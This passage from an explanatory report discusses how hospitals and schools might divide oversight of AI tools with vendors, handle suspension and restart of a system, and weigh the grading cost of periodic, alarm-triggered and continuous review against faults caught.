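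The hospitals' association has an interest in giving the work to vendors, but its point about resources is credible. Even at the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest US health systems, maintaining clinical AI costs far more than expected, its chief AI officer says (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). But a vendor can't tell from its own logs whether nurses have started ignoring an alert or patients are doing worse. A sensible division of work would have the vendor test each version, analyse results from all its hospitals and warn them about faults. Every hospital, however small, would have to share outcomes, report incidents and be able to turn the system off. If a hospital can't do that, a locked version is safer than an adaptive one, though it still needs periodic checks.

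Schabacker wants hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit and bringing it back into use. The last is easy to overlook. Before restarting a system, a hospital should at least test the repaired version on both the cases that led to the suspension and new ones, because the repair may have fixed only the known cases. Requiring a doctor to look at every result isn't enough protection unless the hospital also checks how often doctors catch serious errors.

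### How often to review

An organisation can review a system at fixed intervals, after an alarm or continuously. Suppose the tutor marks 10,000 answers a day and a fault raises its error rate from 5% to 8%, adding 300 wrong marks a day. The alarm in the second row monitors only the inputs, so it needs no human grades until it goes off.

| Review | Answers people grade in a year | Extra wrong marks before the fault is found |
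|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers every 90 days | About 4,000 | 13,500 on average, 27,000 at worst |
| 1,000 answers after each alarm | 6,000, with six alarms | 900 if the alarm takes three days, no limit if it never goes off |
| 100 answers every day, with a CUSUM chart | 36,500 | About 2,100 |

Alarm-triggered review takes little grading work and can be the fastest, but it can miss concept drift altogether. Adding the 90-day review limits the resulting harm. The combination needs about 10,000 grades a year, or 170 hours of work at a minute each, compared with about 610 hours for continuous review.

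Continuous review finds a fault about 38 days sooner, on average, than the 90-day review alone, and so prevents 11,400 wrong marks. If one such fault occurs each year, continuous review prevents about 21 wrong marks for every extra hour of grading. A school might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money for homework. Continuous review is much easier to justify for an alert that helps staff treat sepsis in time, because finding a fault weeks late could lead to deaths.

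Several organisations want the amount of monitoring to depend on risk. The American Hospital Association suggests a range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, and the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper considers scaling monitoring to a device's risk. The Paragon Health Institute (2025) would concentrate extra surveillance on devices with both unpredictable output and a risk of serious harm, and rely on existing safety rules for the rest. That would save money, but predictable software can fail too. The locked models that predicted pupils' answers, for example, lost accuracy over four years.

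An adaptive system needs a review before every release, in addition to any scheduled reviews. If the system is updated monthly, a review every 90 days would miss most versions while they were in use. By the next review, a fault in one of those versions could have altered users' records and the next round of training data.
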